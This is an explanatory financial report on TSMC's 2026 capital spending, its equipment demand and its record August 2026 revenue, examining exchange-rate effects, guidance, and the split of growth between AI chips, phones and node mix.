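# TSMC's 2026 capital spending, its demand for chipmaking equipment and its record August revenue

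## What TSMC makes and what was reported in September 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including most of the processors that train and run AI models. On 2 September 2026, Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, told an industry panel in Taipei that TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would need to buy in 2026 had nearly doubled since the end of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (2026). On 10 September, TSMC (2026) announced August revenue of NT$514.81 billion, a monthly record.

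### A manufacturer without products of its own

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. Its factories, called fabs, each consist of a cleanroom building and the machines inside it. When Morris Chang founded the company in 1987, most chip firms both designed and made their products, and a newcomer with a good design had to rent spare capacity from a firm that might also be a rival. TSMC offered manufacturing without selling chips of its own. It still sells nothing under its own name, and says in its annual report for 2025 that it never competes with its customers. That promise matters commercially because customers have to show a foundry their unreleased designs and their plans for years ahead.

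In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Among the few that matter most for AI, Nvidia and AMD design accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, and sell them to data center owners. Google, Amazon and other large cloud companies also design accelerators for their own use, often with a specialist such as Broadcom. Broadcom helps turn Google's TPU designs into chips that a fab can make, and it also sells network chips. Apple orders the processors for its phones and computers.

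In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei spoke of "customers' customers", by which he meant mainly the cloud companies that buy from TSMC's customers. When Microsoft fills a data center with Nvidia's products, part of what it pays Nvidia goes on to TSMC. Wei added that data centers now also need more CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work beside the accelerators, and that nearly all the companies designing them are TSMC customers.

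### One accelerator from order to server

The panel on which Hou spoke included companies from most of the supply chain. MediaTek designs chips, TSMC makes the wafers, Unimicron makes the boards that go under finished chips, ASE packages and tests the chips, and Foxconn assembles servers. An AI accelerator passes through companies like these in roughly that order.

To design a new accelerator, Nvidia's engineers must first choose a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with its own transistor structure and chip layout rules. TSMC's current nodes have names such as N5, N3 and N2. Such numbers once gave the length of part of the transistor in nanometers (billionths of a meter), but now a smaller number just means a newer generation. If A14, the next full generation after N2, meets TSMC's targets, customers who move to it from N2 will get 10 to 15% more speed at the same power,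 or 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, with close to 20% more circuitry in the same area. Volume production of A14 should start in 2028.

Switching foundries is hard for a chip designer. Wei, borrowing a customer's phrase, told analysts in July that picking a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven." A layout made for TSMC's N3 process does not meet another foundry's design rules, so the designer would have to redo much of the physical design.

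Nvidia's engineers describe the circuits in code, simulate them, and turn the code into a geometric layout. They send the finished files to TSMC, a handover the industry calls tape-out. TSMC uses the files to make a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks.

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, which TSMC buys from specialist suppliers. The fab builds many copies of the chip side by side on the wafer, one layer at a time, and most layers go through a similar cycle. One machine deposits a thin film. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto the resist. A chemical bath washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts into the film where it is uncovered. Other machines clean, polish and measure the result.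 The fab makes the transistors first, then adds a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above them. The whole process takes months and involves many hundreds of steps.

The industry calls these machines tools, and they are the "equipment" in Hou's forecast. A fab needs EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, to print the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for it.

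How many chips a wafer holds depends on their size. For a wafer of diameter d and a die (a single chip, before packaging) of area S, a common approximation is πd²/4S − πd/√(2S), where the second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the rim. A wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 mm², but only about 65 dies of 800 mm², which is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs uses two dies of roughly that size, so one wafer holds enough for about 32 GPUs at most. Defects also waste more of the wafer when dies are large, because a flaw that ruins one die removes 1/65 of a wafer's output for Nvidia, compared with 1/640 for a maker of phone chips. Designers reduce this loss by including spare circuits, so that a die with a small fault can still be sold with the faulty part switched off.

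Testing begins while the wafer is still whole. Fine needles touch the contacts of each die to check that its circuits respond, and only dies that pass go on to packaging. The packaged chips are then tested again.

Packaging used to be a low-cost part of chipmaking, which consisted of gluing the die to a base, connecting it and sealing it. AI accelerators changed that because they need to exchange data with memory far faster than ordinary circuit-board wiring allows. Advanced packaging makes this possible by joining several chips into one unit. In CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), TSMC's main method for AI chips, the processor dies sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer with very fine wiring. This assembly is then mounted on a substrate, the small board that connects it to the outside. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

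These units are growing. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, quotes Wei as saying that TSMC already mass-produces packages with five times the area of a single lithographic exposure and is developing versions of nine and fourteen times. Packaging can also limit output however many wafers the fab produces, because a processor die can't be used without a package and memory. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and at the September panel Unimicron's chairman said that AI demand had worsened a shortage of substrates.

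The packaged accelerator then goes to a server maker such as Foxconn, which mounts it on a board with CPUs, network chips, power supplies and cooling, and fits the boards into racks. Nvidia's larger systems link 72 GPUs in one rack. Finally, the racks are installed in a data center, where the chips cannot run until the building and its power connection are ready.

### TSMC's position in the market

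TSMC held 72.5% of the world foundry market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) describes this share as a record. TrendForce had put the share at 70.2% in the same quarter of 2025, LaPedus reports in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*.

This percentage covers both old and new nodes but excludes the chips that Intel and the memory makers produce for themselves. It is a share of revenue, not of wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* lists rising wafer prices among the company's advantages that year, along with its volume on the newest nodes and its packaging business, so part of the gain probably came from higher prices.

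TSMC's share is higher for AI. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (April 2026) credits it with over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI. "Most advanced" has no fixed boundary, so the figure is better read as "nearly all" than as a measurement. TSMC's main rivals at this level are Samsung and Intel. When an analyst asked in July whether customers might move to them, Wei answered that a customer has to learn the new technology, try it on test chips and wait for capacity, which takes about five years in total. He has an interest in saying so, but chip designs are tied to one manufacturer's process, which supports his answer at least for products already under way.

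TSMC uses "advanced" more broadly, for N7 and everything newer. The table shows how much of its wafer revenue came from each of these nodes. The second-quarter figures are from TSMC (2026), and the third-quarter figures are from the October call.

| Node | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | 3% | 8% |
| N3 | 30% | 33% |
| N5 | 33% | 28% |
| N7 | 11% | 10% |
| All advanced nodes | 77% | 79% |

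Most of this money comes from N3 and N5, not from the newest node, N2. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for instance, belong to the N5 generation. N2 went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025 and brought in only 8% of wafer revenue three quarters later, although TSMC had been paying for its development and tools for years.

### The order in which money moves

Because TSMC spends money before the resulting revenue arrives, it has to estimate demand years ahead. Customers tell the company how many wafers they expect to need, and cloud companies give their own outlook. TSMC then makes its own estimate rather than simply adding up these numbers, working down from the whole market and up from individual products. It also checks whether the data centers that will receive the chips are being built. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the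 truth together is not a truth", because a chief executive's job is to be aggressive.

TSMC uses the estimate to plan its capacity, the number of wafers its fabs can process in a given time, and then works out which tools to buy. Hou's forecast concerns this stage. TSMC then orders the tools and pays for them from its capital budget, which is $60–64 billion for 2026. Before the new capacity can produce wafers that customers will pay for, suppliers have to build the tools, and TSMC's engineers have to install them and tune the process until enough of the dies work.

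TSMC buys its tools long before it makes wafers with them. Very roughly four more months then pass between incurring the cost of making an average wafer and receiving the customer's money. At the end of June, TSMC's inventory, which includes wafers still moving through the fabs, stood at 87 days, and its customers were taking 29 days on average to pay.

The two September figures cover different periods. Most of the wafers behind August's revenue probably entered the fabs in spring or early summer, and they ran largely on tools that TSMC had bought in 2025 or earlier. Analysts cited in *TSMC posts record monthly revenue for August on strong AI demand* (Chang and Kao, 2026) attributed the revenue to demand for new smartphones as well as AI. Hou was talking about tools to be bought during 2026, and most of their output is still to come.

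TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how long it can take for spending on equipment to bring in revenue. In May TrendForce reported that tools would start to move in during the second half of 2026. By the October call installation was under way, and TSMC expected volume production to begin in the third quarter of 2027, a little earlier than planned. Some spending pays off sooner, such as converting N5 tools in Taiwan to make N3 wafers, which does not require a new building. A fall in AI demand in 2027 would not change the August revenue record, but TSMC would still own the new tools.

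## What the August 2026 revenue record measures

TSMC's monthly revenue is the value of what the company and its subsidiaries, including the one that runs the Arizona fabs, sold to outside customers during a calendar month. This "consolidated" figure excludes sales between companies in the group. Most of the revenue comes from processed wafers, and the rest from services such as packaging, testing and mask-making. Under international accounting rules, a company books a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, whether or not the customer has paid, so August's NT$514.81 billion counts chips that customers took control of in August.

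### Taiwan's monthly reporting rule

Article 36 of Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act requires listed companies to publish each month's revenue by the 10th of the next month, whereas listed companies in the United States have to publish theirs only once a quarter. Shen (2015), in *Impact of Monthly Revenue Announcement to Investment Strategy*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, calls the rule peculiar to Taiwan and says it is meant to give investors more timely information. The rule is decades old, as the financial regulator's list of filing duties cites an order on the subject from August 1988. Until the end of 2012, companies had to publish only the parent company's own revenue each month, so older figures may not be comparable with today's.

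Investors use the revenue announcements. Shen examined 18,782 of them from 2013 and 2014 and found that share prices moved with the news, more sharply when it was bad.

TSMC's monthly figures are unaudited, according to a note under the table in its *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026). But the amounts for July, August and September add up to NT$1,494.24 billion, the same total TSMC reported in its quarterly results in October.

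The August release gives the month's revenue, the total since January and the percentage changes. It doesn't cover profit, customers, products or process nodes, and it doesn't give the number of wafers or their price. Readers therefore can't tell whether TSMC sold more wafers or charged more for each one, or how much of the revenue came from AI. The quarterly results fill some of these gaps, and they show that profit can grow at a very different rate from revenue. Third-quarter revenue was 17.6% higher than in the second quarter, but net profit was only 8% higher, according to 金融界's *台积电三季度业绩超预期创新高，魏哲家称全年美元营收预计增长约44%* (2026).

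### Revenue from January to October 2026

TSMC's August revenue was 10.1%, or about NT$47 billion, higher than July's and 53.3% higher than in August 2025. It was the company's fourth monthly record in a row, after May, June and July, and the first above NT$500 billion.

The August record stood until October. Revenue slipped slightly to NT$511.86 billion in September, then rose to NT$586.89 billion in October (黃, 2026, *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*). TSMC has until 10 December to publish November's figure. The last column of the table shows each month's average revenue per calendar day.

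| Month (2026) | Revenue, NT$ billion | Change on previous month | Change on year earlier | Revenue per day, NT$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 401.26 | +19.8% | +36.8% | 12.9 |
| February | 317.66 | −20.8% | +22.2% | 11.3 |
| March | 415.19 | +30.7% | +45.2% | 13.4 |
| April | 410.73 | −1.1% | +17.5% | 13.7 |
| May | 416.98 | +1.5% | +30.1% | 13.5 |
| June | 442.68 | +6.2% | +67.9% | 14.8 |
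| July | 467.58 | +5.6% | +44.7% | 15.1 |
| August | 514.81 | +10.1% | +53.3% | 16.6 |
| September | 511.86 | −0.6% | +54.6% | 17.1 |
| October | 586.89 | +14.7% | +59.7% | 18.9 |

Some of the small changes in monthly revenue come from the different lengths of the months. Revenue fell in September, but September is one day shorter than August and its revenue per day was almost 3% higher, so the fall is not a sign of weaker business. May's revenue exceeded April's to set a record only because May is a day longer, as TSMC took in slightly more per day in April. August's record does not depend on the length of the month, because July also has 31 days.

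Even the daily averages are rough. Fabs run around the clock, but finished wafers ship in batches. If a large shipment leaves on the last day of a month instead of the first day of the next, all its revenue counts toward the earlier month. Daily revenue fell 12% from January to February, then rose 18% in March. TSMC's production is unlikely to have swung that much, because a wafer spends months in the fab.

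### Why June grew faster than August

The usual way to remove seasonal effects, such as the autumn demand for phone chips, is to compare a month with the same month a year earlier. The result depends as much on the earlier month as on the later one. June 2026 had the year's highest year-on-year growth, at 67.9%, although TSMC's revenue was far higher in August, September and October.

June's growth rate is so high partly because June 2025 was weak. TSMC (2025) reported revenue of NT$263.71 billion for that month, 17.7% less than in May. TrendForce's *TSMC Revenue Plunges 17.7% MoM in June* (2025) reports that investors cited by the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times blamed a stronger New Taiwan (NT) dollar, and adds that AI demand was stable. Chen (2025), in *TSMC posts record Q2 revenue despite strong currency headwinds*, also attributes the fall to the currency. TSMC bills most customers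 in US dollars but reports in NT dollars, so the same sales convert to fewer NT dollars when the NT dollar rises.

The NT dollar's rise that spring was too small to explain June's 17.7% drop in revenue. The currency rose unusually fast, by more than 10% over the second quarter, according to *TSMC states exchange rates are uncontrollable* (Chen and Chen, 2025). TSMC's results for the quarter imply an average rate of about NT$31.05 to the US dollar. For the currency alone to cause the drop, the rate would have had to fall to about 25.6 within a month. It averaged 29.9 in the following quarter, when the NT dollar was even stronger.

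Currency movements alone are also unlikely to explain the revenue for July 2025. TSMC (2025) reported a 22.5% increase from June, to NT$323.17 billion, but the NT dollar did not weaken by a comparable amount. TSMC's sales in US dollars must therefore have dipped in June and recovered in July. The most likely reason is the timing of shipments, since the second quarter as a whole was a record, with revenue in US dollars 17.8% above the first quarter's.

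Revenue in June 2026 grew 67.9% year on year, but growth would have been roughly 38% if June 2025 revenue had matched the average of May and July 2025, about NT$322 billion. Growth in April 2026 was only 17.5%, partly because April 2025 was the strongest month of its quarter, at about NT$350 billion. These distortions largely cancel out over the whole second quarter, when revenue grew 36.0%.

A weak comparison month did not inflate August's 53.3% growth rate, because revenue in August 2025 was NT$335.77 billion, slightly above the monthly average for that quarter. October's 59.7% growth looks even stronger, because the comparison month, October 2025, had the highest monthly revenue of 2025.

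### Growth in NT dollars and in US dollars

The exchange rate does flatter August's growth, because the NT dollar was weaker in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier. If *e* is the average number of NT dollars per US dollar, the two growth rates are related by

1 + growth in NT dollars = (1 + growth in US dollars) × (*e* this year / *e* last year).

TSMC's third-quarter revenue grew by 50.9% in NT dollars but by 41.2% in US dollars, because the US dollar gained 6.9% against the NT dollar (1.412 × 1.069 ≈ 1.51). TSMC (2025) reported revenue of NT$989.92 billion, or $33.10 billion, for the third quarter of 2025, which implies an exchange rate of NT$29.91 per US dollar. A year later, revenue was NT$1,494.24 billion, or $46.72 billion, which implies a rate of NT$31.98.

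For August alone, growth in US dollars depends on whose conversion is used. Chang and Kao put August 2026 revenue at $16.32 billion. TVBS News' *Taiwan Semiconductor posts strong August revenue gains* (2025) gives $11.08 billion for August 2025, which would make growth 47%. LatestLY (2025) converts the same August 2025 revenue to $10.49 billion, which would make growth 56%, higher than in NT dollars. TSMC's monthly releases give no US dollar amounts, so they can't resolve the difference.

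The average exchange rates in TSMC's quarterly results are a better basis for converting revenue to dollars, since they reflect the rates at which it booked its sales. At those rates, revenue rose about 43%, from $11.23 billion in August 2025 to $16.10 billion in August 2026. The rates for August may have differed a little from the quarterly averages, but probably not enough to bring the growth back to 53%.

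The currency matters even more in judging whether growth is speeding up. The next table gives both growth rates for six quarters. Most of the figures come from TSMC's results, but those for the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from its monthly revenue and the growth rates it reported later.

| Quarter | Revenue, US$ billion | NT dollars per US dollar | Growth on year earlier, NT dollars | Growth on year earlier, US dollars |
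|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 30.07 | 31.05 | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| July–September 2025 | 33.10 | 29.91 | 30.3% | 40.8% |
| October–December 2025 | 33.73 | 31.01 | 20.5% | 25.5% |
| January–March 2026 | 35.9 | 31.6 | 35.1% | 41% |
| April–June 2026 | 40.20 | 31.60 | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| July–September 2026 | 46.72 | 31.98 | 50.9% | 41.2% |

In US dollars, the currency its customers pay in, TSMC's third-quarter sales grew about as fast in 2026 (41.2%) as in 2025 (40.8%). In NT dollars, growth rose from 30.3% to 50.9% because exchange-rate changes lowered the 2025 figure and raised the 2026 one.

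The exchange rate should add less to October's growth, only about 2.5%, because it averaged 31.01 in the last quarter of 2025 and TSMC assumes 31.8 for the last quarter of 2026. At these rates, October's growth of 59.7% becomes about 56% in US dollars, well above the 43% for August. Most of the acceleration since the summer therefore doesn't come from the currency, although one month is a short period to judge by, as June 2025 showed.

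### The third quarter against TSMC's guidance

Revenue can be compared with TSMC's own published forecast, called guidance, as well as with past revenue. The company gives revenue guidance for one quarter at a time, in US dollars and with an assumed exchange rate. In July it forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6–45.8 billion, or about NT$1,427–1,466 billion at the assumed rate of NT$32 to the dollar.

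From July's revenue, analysts cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's July sales hit record high* (2026) calculated that August and September would have to average NT$479.81–499.01 billion for TSMC to meet its guidance for the quarter. Meeting the guidance therefore required record months, so part of August's record was expected. The news on 10 September was that August revenue had exceeded the top of this range by almost NT$16 billion. September revenue exceeded it by almost NT$13 billion.

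The quarter's revenue of $46.72 billion was 2% above the top of the guidance, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). This time the exchange rate had almost no effect, because it averaged 31.98, close to the 32 that TSMC had assumed.

Outside analysts were also too cautious. Business Standard's *TSMC Q3 revenue surges 50% to $46.71 billion, beats market forecast* (2026) reports a market forecast of NT$1.46 trillion, drawn from 19 analysts. July and August revenue was already known, so the forecast implied about NT$478 billion for September, about NT$37 billion less than August. Either the analysts expected a sharp drop or some had not updated their estimates.

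TSMC's revenue also slightly exceeded its guidance a year earlier, when it forecast $31.8–33.0 billion and reported $33.10 billion. Two quarters are too few to establish a pattern, but TSMC plans its output months ahead, so it can forecast the current quarter fairly well, and missing a forecast hurts it more than beating one.

### Fourth-quarter and full-year guidance

TSMC expects revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion in the last quarter of 2026, or NT$1,663–1,727 billion at its assumed exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar. The midpoint is 14% above the third quarter and 58% above the last quarter of 2025.

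黃 calculates that after October's revenue of NT$586.89 billion, TSMC needs to average about NT$570 billion in November and December to reach the top of its guidance range. By the same calculation, it needs to average NT$538 billion to reach the bottom. Both averages are below October's revenue, so TSMC could meet its guidance without setting another monthly record.

A drop after October would not be unusual. TSMC (2025) reported that revenue fell from NT$367.47 billion in October 2025 to NT$343.61 billion in November, and it fell again to about NT$335 billion in December. If the last quarter of 2026 followed the same pattern, revenue would total about NT$1,671 billion, or $52.5 billion, close to the bottom of the guided range. November revenue of NT$550 billion would therefore fit the guidance, and it would be 6% lower than in October and 60% higher than a year earlier.

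TSMC raised its 2026 revenue growth forecast three times. In January it expected revenue in US dollars to grow by close to 30%, in April by more than 30%, and in July by slightly more than 40%. In October it raised the forecast to about 44% and left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC's 2025 revenue was about $122.4 billion, so the difference between 30% and 44% growth is about $17 billion.

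TSMC's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $122.8 billion, slightly more than in all of 2025. Adding the fourth-quarter guidance gives $175.1–177.1 billion for the year, or growth of 43.0–44.7%. The 44% growth figure therefore follows from the quarterly guidance and isn't additional good news.

In July, TSMC forecast that revenue would grow "slightly more than" 40% in 2026. Growth of 40% meant about $171 billion for the year, which left roughly $50 billion, or a little more, for the fourth quarter after subtracting first-half revenue and the midpoint of third-quarter guidance. By October, the midpoint of TSMC's fourth-quarter guidance was $53.3 billion. TSMC had therefore raised its expectations for that quarter by up to $3 billion in three months, in addition to the $1.5 billion by which third-quarter revenue exceeded the midpoint of its guidance.

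## How much of TSMC's revenue comes from AI

AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The high-performance computing (HPC) platform, which includes accelerators, brought in 58%. The HPC share was about three times the accelerator share, but news reports often treat it as the AI share. HPC's share had grown to 68% by the third quarter of 2026, and the accelerator share for that quarter has to be estimated.

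### What the platform figures show about August

TSMC gave no breakdown of its August revenue, so the claim that AI drove the record is an inference from its quarterly results. Those results divide revenue by platform, meaning the kind of device a chip goes into. The platforms are HPC, smartphones, the "internet of things" (small connected devices), cars and digital consumer electronics.

The table shows the two largest platforms and their growth from the previous quarter. The figures for the end of 2025 are from the January call, and those for the first quarter of 2026 are from TSMC (2026). The last two rows come from the July and October calls.

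| Quarter | HPC share of revenue | HPC growth | Smartphone share of revenue | Smartphone growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 55% | +4% | 32% | +11% |
| January–March 2026 | 61% | +20% | 26% | −11% |
| April–June 2026 | 66% | +20% | 22% | −4% |
| July–September 2026 | 68% | +22% | 21% | +10% |

Compounding the four quarterly growth rates in each column gives growth over a full year, which removes the seasonal swings in phone orders. HPC revenue was about 83% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (1.04 × 1.20 × 1.20 × 1.22 ≈ 1.83), while smartphone revenue was about 4% higher. Because the published rates are rounded, both results could be off by two or three percentage points, which is far less than the gap between them.

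TSMC's total revenue rose by NT$504 billion over the same year, and HPC accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase. This is the best evidence that AI drove the August record, but it is indirect because it covers a whole quarter and HPC also includes processors for ordinary servers and PCs.

### What TSMC counts as an AI accelerator

The definition TSMC gave in January 2025 covers GPUs and custom chips that train or run AI models in data centers, plus the controller chips in high-bandwidth memory. Wei confirmed in October 2026 that it excludes server CPUs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

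If "high-teens" means 17 to 19%, accelerators brought in $21–23 billion of TSMC's $122 billion in revenue in 2025. HPC as a whole brought in about $71 billion, which leaves $48–50 billion from other products such as server and PC processors and network chips.

These figures give a rough range for accelerators' share of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when HPC revenue was about $31.8 billion. If accelerators had grown as fast as the rest of HPC since 2025, they would have brought in about $10 billion, or 21% of TSMC's revenue. If the rest of HPC had instead stayed at its 2025 average of about $12 billion a quarter, accelerators would have brought in nearly $20 billion, or 42%. The true share is probably between the two, because demand for server CPUs and network chips has grown too.

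In January, TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by a "mid-to-high-fifties" percentage a year on average from 2024 to 2029. At 55 to 58% a year, it would be nine or ten times as large in 2029 as in 2024. TSMC expected total revenue to grow by about 25% a year over the same period, which would triple it. The accelerator share of revenue would therefore also roughly triple.

These forecasts now look too low. TSMC's revenue grew 35.9% in 2025, and the company expects growth of about 44% in 2026. To average only 25% over the five years, growth would have to slow to about 16% a year from 2027 to 2029. When an analyst asked for a new accelerator forecast in July, Wei declined to give a number and said only that growth was "stronger than what we said before." In October, he said of the old forecast that "it probably will be higher," EconoTimes reports.

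The platform figures support him. In US dollars, HPC revenue grew about 70% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If accelerator revenue had grown only 55 to 58%, the other HPC chips would have had to grow faster than accelerators. That would be surprising, though possible in a year when CPUs were scarce.

### Server CPUs, network chips and phone processors

Neither the HPC figure nor the accelerator figure measures everything that customers buy from TSMC because of AI. The next table shows where the two figures and that total differ.

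| Chip | In the HPC platform | In TSMC's accelerator figure | Bought because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center GPU or Google TPU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server CPU for AI agents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network chip in an AI data center | Yes | No | Yes |
| PC processor | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Phone processor | No | No | Mostly no |

Server CPUs are the most important of the chips that the accelerator figure leaves out. An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running code and checking the results. The model runs on accelerators, but much of the other work runs on CPUs, so a data center that serves many agents needs more CPUs. In October, TSMC said demand for these CPUs was growing and still far exceeded what it could supply, according to 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026).

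TSMC also has to divide its leading-edge wafers between CPUs and accelerators. Wei said in July that both use the same processes, and that TSMC was working with its customers to allocate wafers so that the chips come out in the right ratio. If CPUs ran short, TSMC could move wafers to them from accelerators. Accelerator revenue could then fall even though AI demand hadn't weakened, so that figure alone would be misleading.

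Nobody can sort all CPUs into AI and non-AI. A cloud company can use the same model of CPU to run AI agents or host an online shop, and can change the use after installing the chip.

Network chips are easier to classify as AI chips when they link accelerators, since the accelerators would be of little use without them. According to 张, Wei told analysts in October that demand for network chips was adding to demand for accelerators and agent CPUs. TSMC has also begun production on COUPE, a platform for optical connections, which Wei expects data centers to adopt because they need more bandwidth for less power.

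The case for counting phone processors as AI revenue is weaker. Many can run small AI models, but most people would buy a phone without that feature. AI may also reduce phone sales. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. Memory is one of those components, and AI data centers buy large amounts of it. A full account of AI's effect on TSMC's revenue would subtract any phone chip sales lost for this reason.

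The range for accelerators also gives a rough estimate of this broader quantity. If AI caused all the growth in HPC revenue since 2025, whether from accelerators, CPUs or network chips, adding that growth to 2025 accelerator revenue gives the same 42% of third-quarter revenue as before. The true share would be higher if many of the other HPC chips sold in 2025 were already going into AI data centers, and lower if ordinary servers and PCs contributed to the growth. A reasonable guess is between 40% and 50% of TSMC's revenue. The true share can't be much above 68%, because few chips outside HPC are bought for AI.

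### How much of the growth came from phones

Analysts credited new smartphones as well as AI for the August record. On 9 September, Apple presented the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, whose A20 Pro processor is made on N2, according to 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*. TSMC has to deliver the processors before the phones can be assembled, so many of them probably left its fabs during the summer.

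Multiplying a platform's share of revenue in the earlier quarter by its growth rate gives an estimate of how much it contributed to TSMC's growth. Smartphones made up 22% of second-quarter revenue and grew by 10%, so they added 2.2 percentage points.

| Platform | Share of second-quarter revenue | Growth in third quarter | Percentage points added | NT$ billion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 66% | +22% | 14.5 | 184 |
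| Smartphone | 22% | +10% | 2.2 | 28 |
| Automotive | 4% | +23% | 0.9 | 12 |
| Internet of things | 5% | +5% | 0.3 | 3 |
| Digital consumer electronics | 1% | −12% | −0.1 | −2 |

The platforms' contributions to growth add up to about 17.8 percentage points. This is closer to TSMC's revenue growth in NT dollars (17.6%) than in US dollars (16.2%), so the platform growth rates are almost certainly in NT dollars. The remaining difference of about 0.2 points comes from rounding and from the roughly 2% of revenue outside the listed platforms.

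HPC therefore supplied about 82% of the growth between the two quarters, and phones about 12%. Because the published figures are rounded, the HPC share could be anywhere from 80% to 84%, and the phone share could be about 13%.

Phones may have mattered more in the NT$47 billion rise in revenue from July to August. Smartphone revenue for the third quarter was about NT$314 billion, or an average of NT$105 billion a month, but TSMC may not have shipped the chips evenly. If it shipped NT$85 billion worth in July and NT$115 billion in August, phones would account for NT$30 billion of the increase. TSMC publishes nothing that rules this out.

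Phones account for much less of the growth since August 2025. August revenue rose by NT$179 billion from a year earlier, while smartphone revenue for the whole third quarter rose by only about NT$13 billion. Even if all of that increase fell in August, it would be 7% of the month's growth. A change in shipping schedules between the two years could raise the percentage, but phones are very unlikely to be the main cause.

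The size of Apple's N2 orders isn't public. N2 brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, or at most about $4 billion from all customers combined. Apple's share must be smaller if other customers were already receiving N2 chips. TSMC says demand for N2 comes from both smartphones and HPC.

TSMC doesn't name its customers in its quarterly results, so they don't show how much Apple or Nvidia spends in total. In July an analyst at Arete Research suggested that TSMC depended more than ever on its five largest customers. Wei answered that this didn't concern him and that many new companies were entering the AI industry. Exact customer shares would help, but they wouldn't show the split between AI and phones, because Nvidia also sells graphics chips for games and Apple puts its own processors in computers.

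### Volume, price and product mix

TSMC's revenue can grow when it sells more wafers, when it charges more for the same kind of wafer, or when customers move to more expensive kinds, which is a change in product mix. Suppose a foundry sells 50 old wafers at $5,000 each and 50 new ones at $15,000 each. Its average revenue per wafer is $10,000. If customers then buy 40 old wafers and 60 new ones, the average rises to $11,000, even though neither price has changed.

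Volume is the easiest factor to separate, because TSMC publishes the number of wafers it ships. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists shipments of 15.02 million wafers (300 mm equivalents) for 2025, up 16.4% from 12.91 million in 2024. Revenue in US dollars rose by 35.9%, so revenue per wafer rose by 16.8% (1.359 ÷ 1.164 ≈ 1.168), from about $7,000 to $8,150. Volume and revenue per wafer thus contributed about equally to growth in 2025.

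These amounts average old and new nodes and include what TSMC earns from packaging and other services, so they are not wafer prices. If TSMC packaged more of the same wafers, its revenue per wafer would rise even if every price stayed the same.

Changes in product mix can strongly affect revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC shipped 3% fewer wafers than in the previous quarter, yet its revenue in US dollars rose by 1.9% as N3's share of wafer revenue increased from 23% to 28%. AI probably wasn't the main reason, because smartphone revenue grew by 11% that quarter and HPC revenue by only 4%.

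A move to newer nodes is not necessarily a sign of AI demand, because in 2025 the leading AI chips were a generation behind the leading phone chips. According to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, AMD's MI300 accelerators and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs belonged to the N5 generation, while Apple and MediaTek were using N3.

N2 rose from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and N3 rose from 30% to 33%. If wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue, N3 accounted for about 9 of the 17.6 percentage points of growth and N2 for about 6. N5 accounted for almost none because its share fell.

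N2 contributed 6 points, much more than the 2.2 points from all smartphone chips, but this doesn't prove that AI customers bought the N2 wafers. When Apple moves a processor from N3 to N2, its spending rises on N2 and falls on N3. TSMC can then sell the freed N3 capacity to makers of AI chips. In that case, phones could account for most of the growth in N2, and AI for even more of the growth in N3 than the node figures suggest. Checking this would require revenue broken down by both node and platform, which TSMC doesn't publish.

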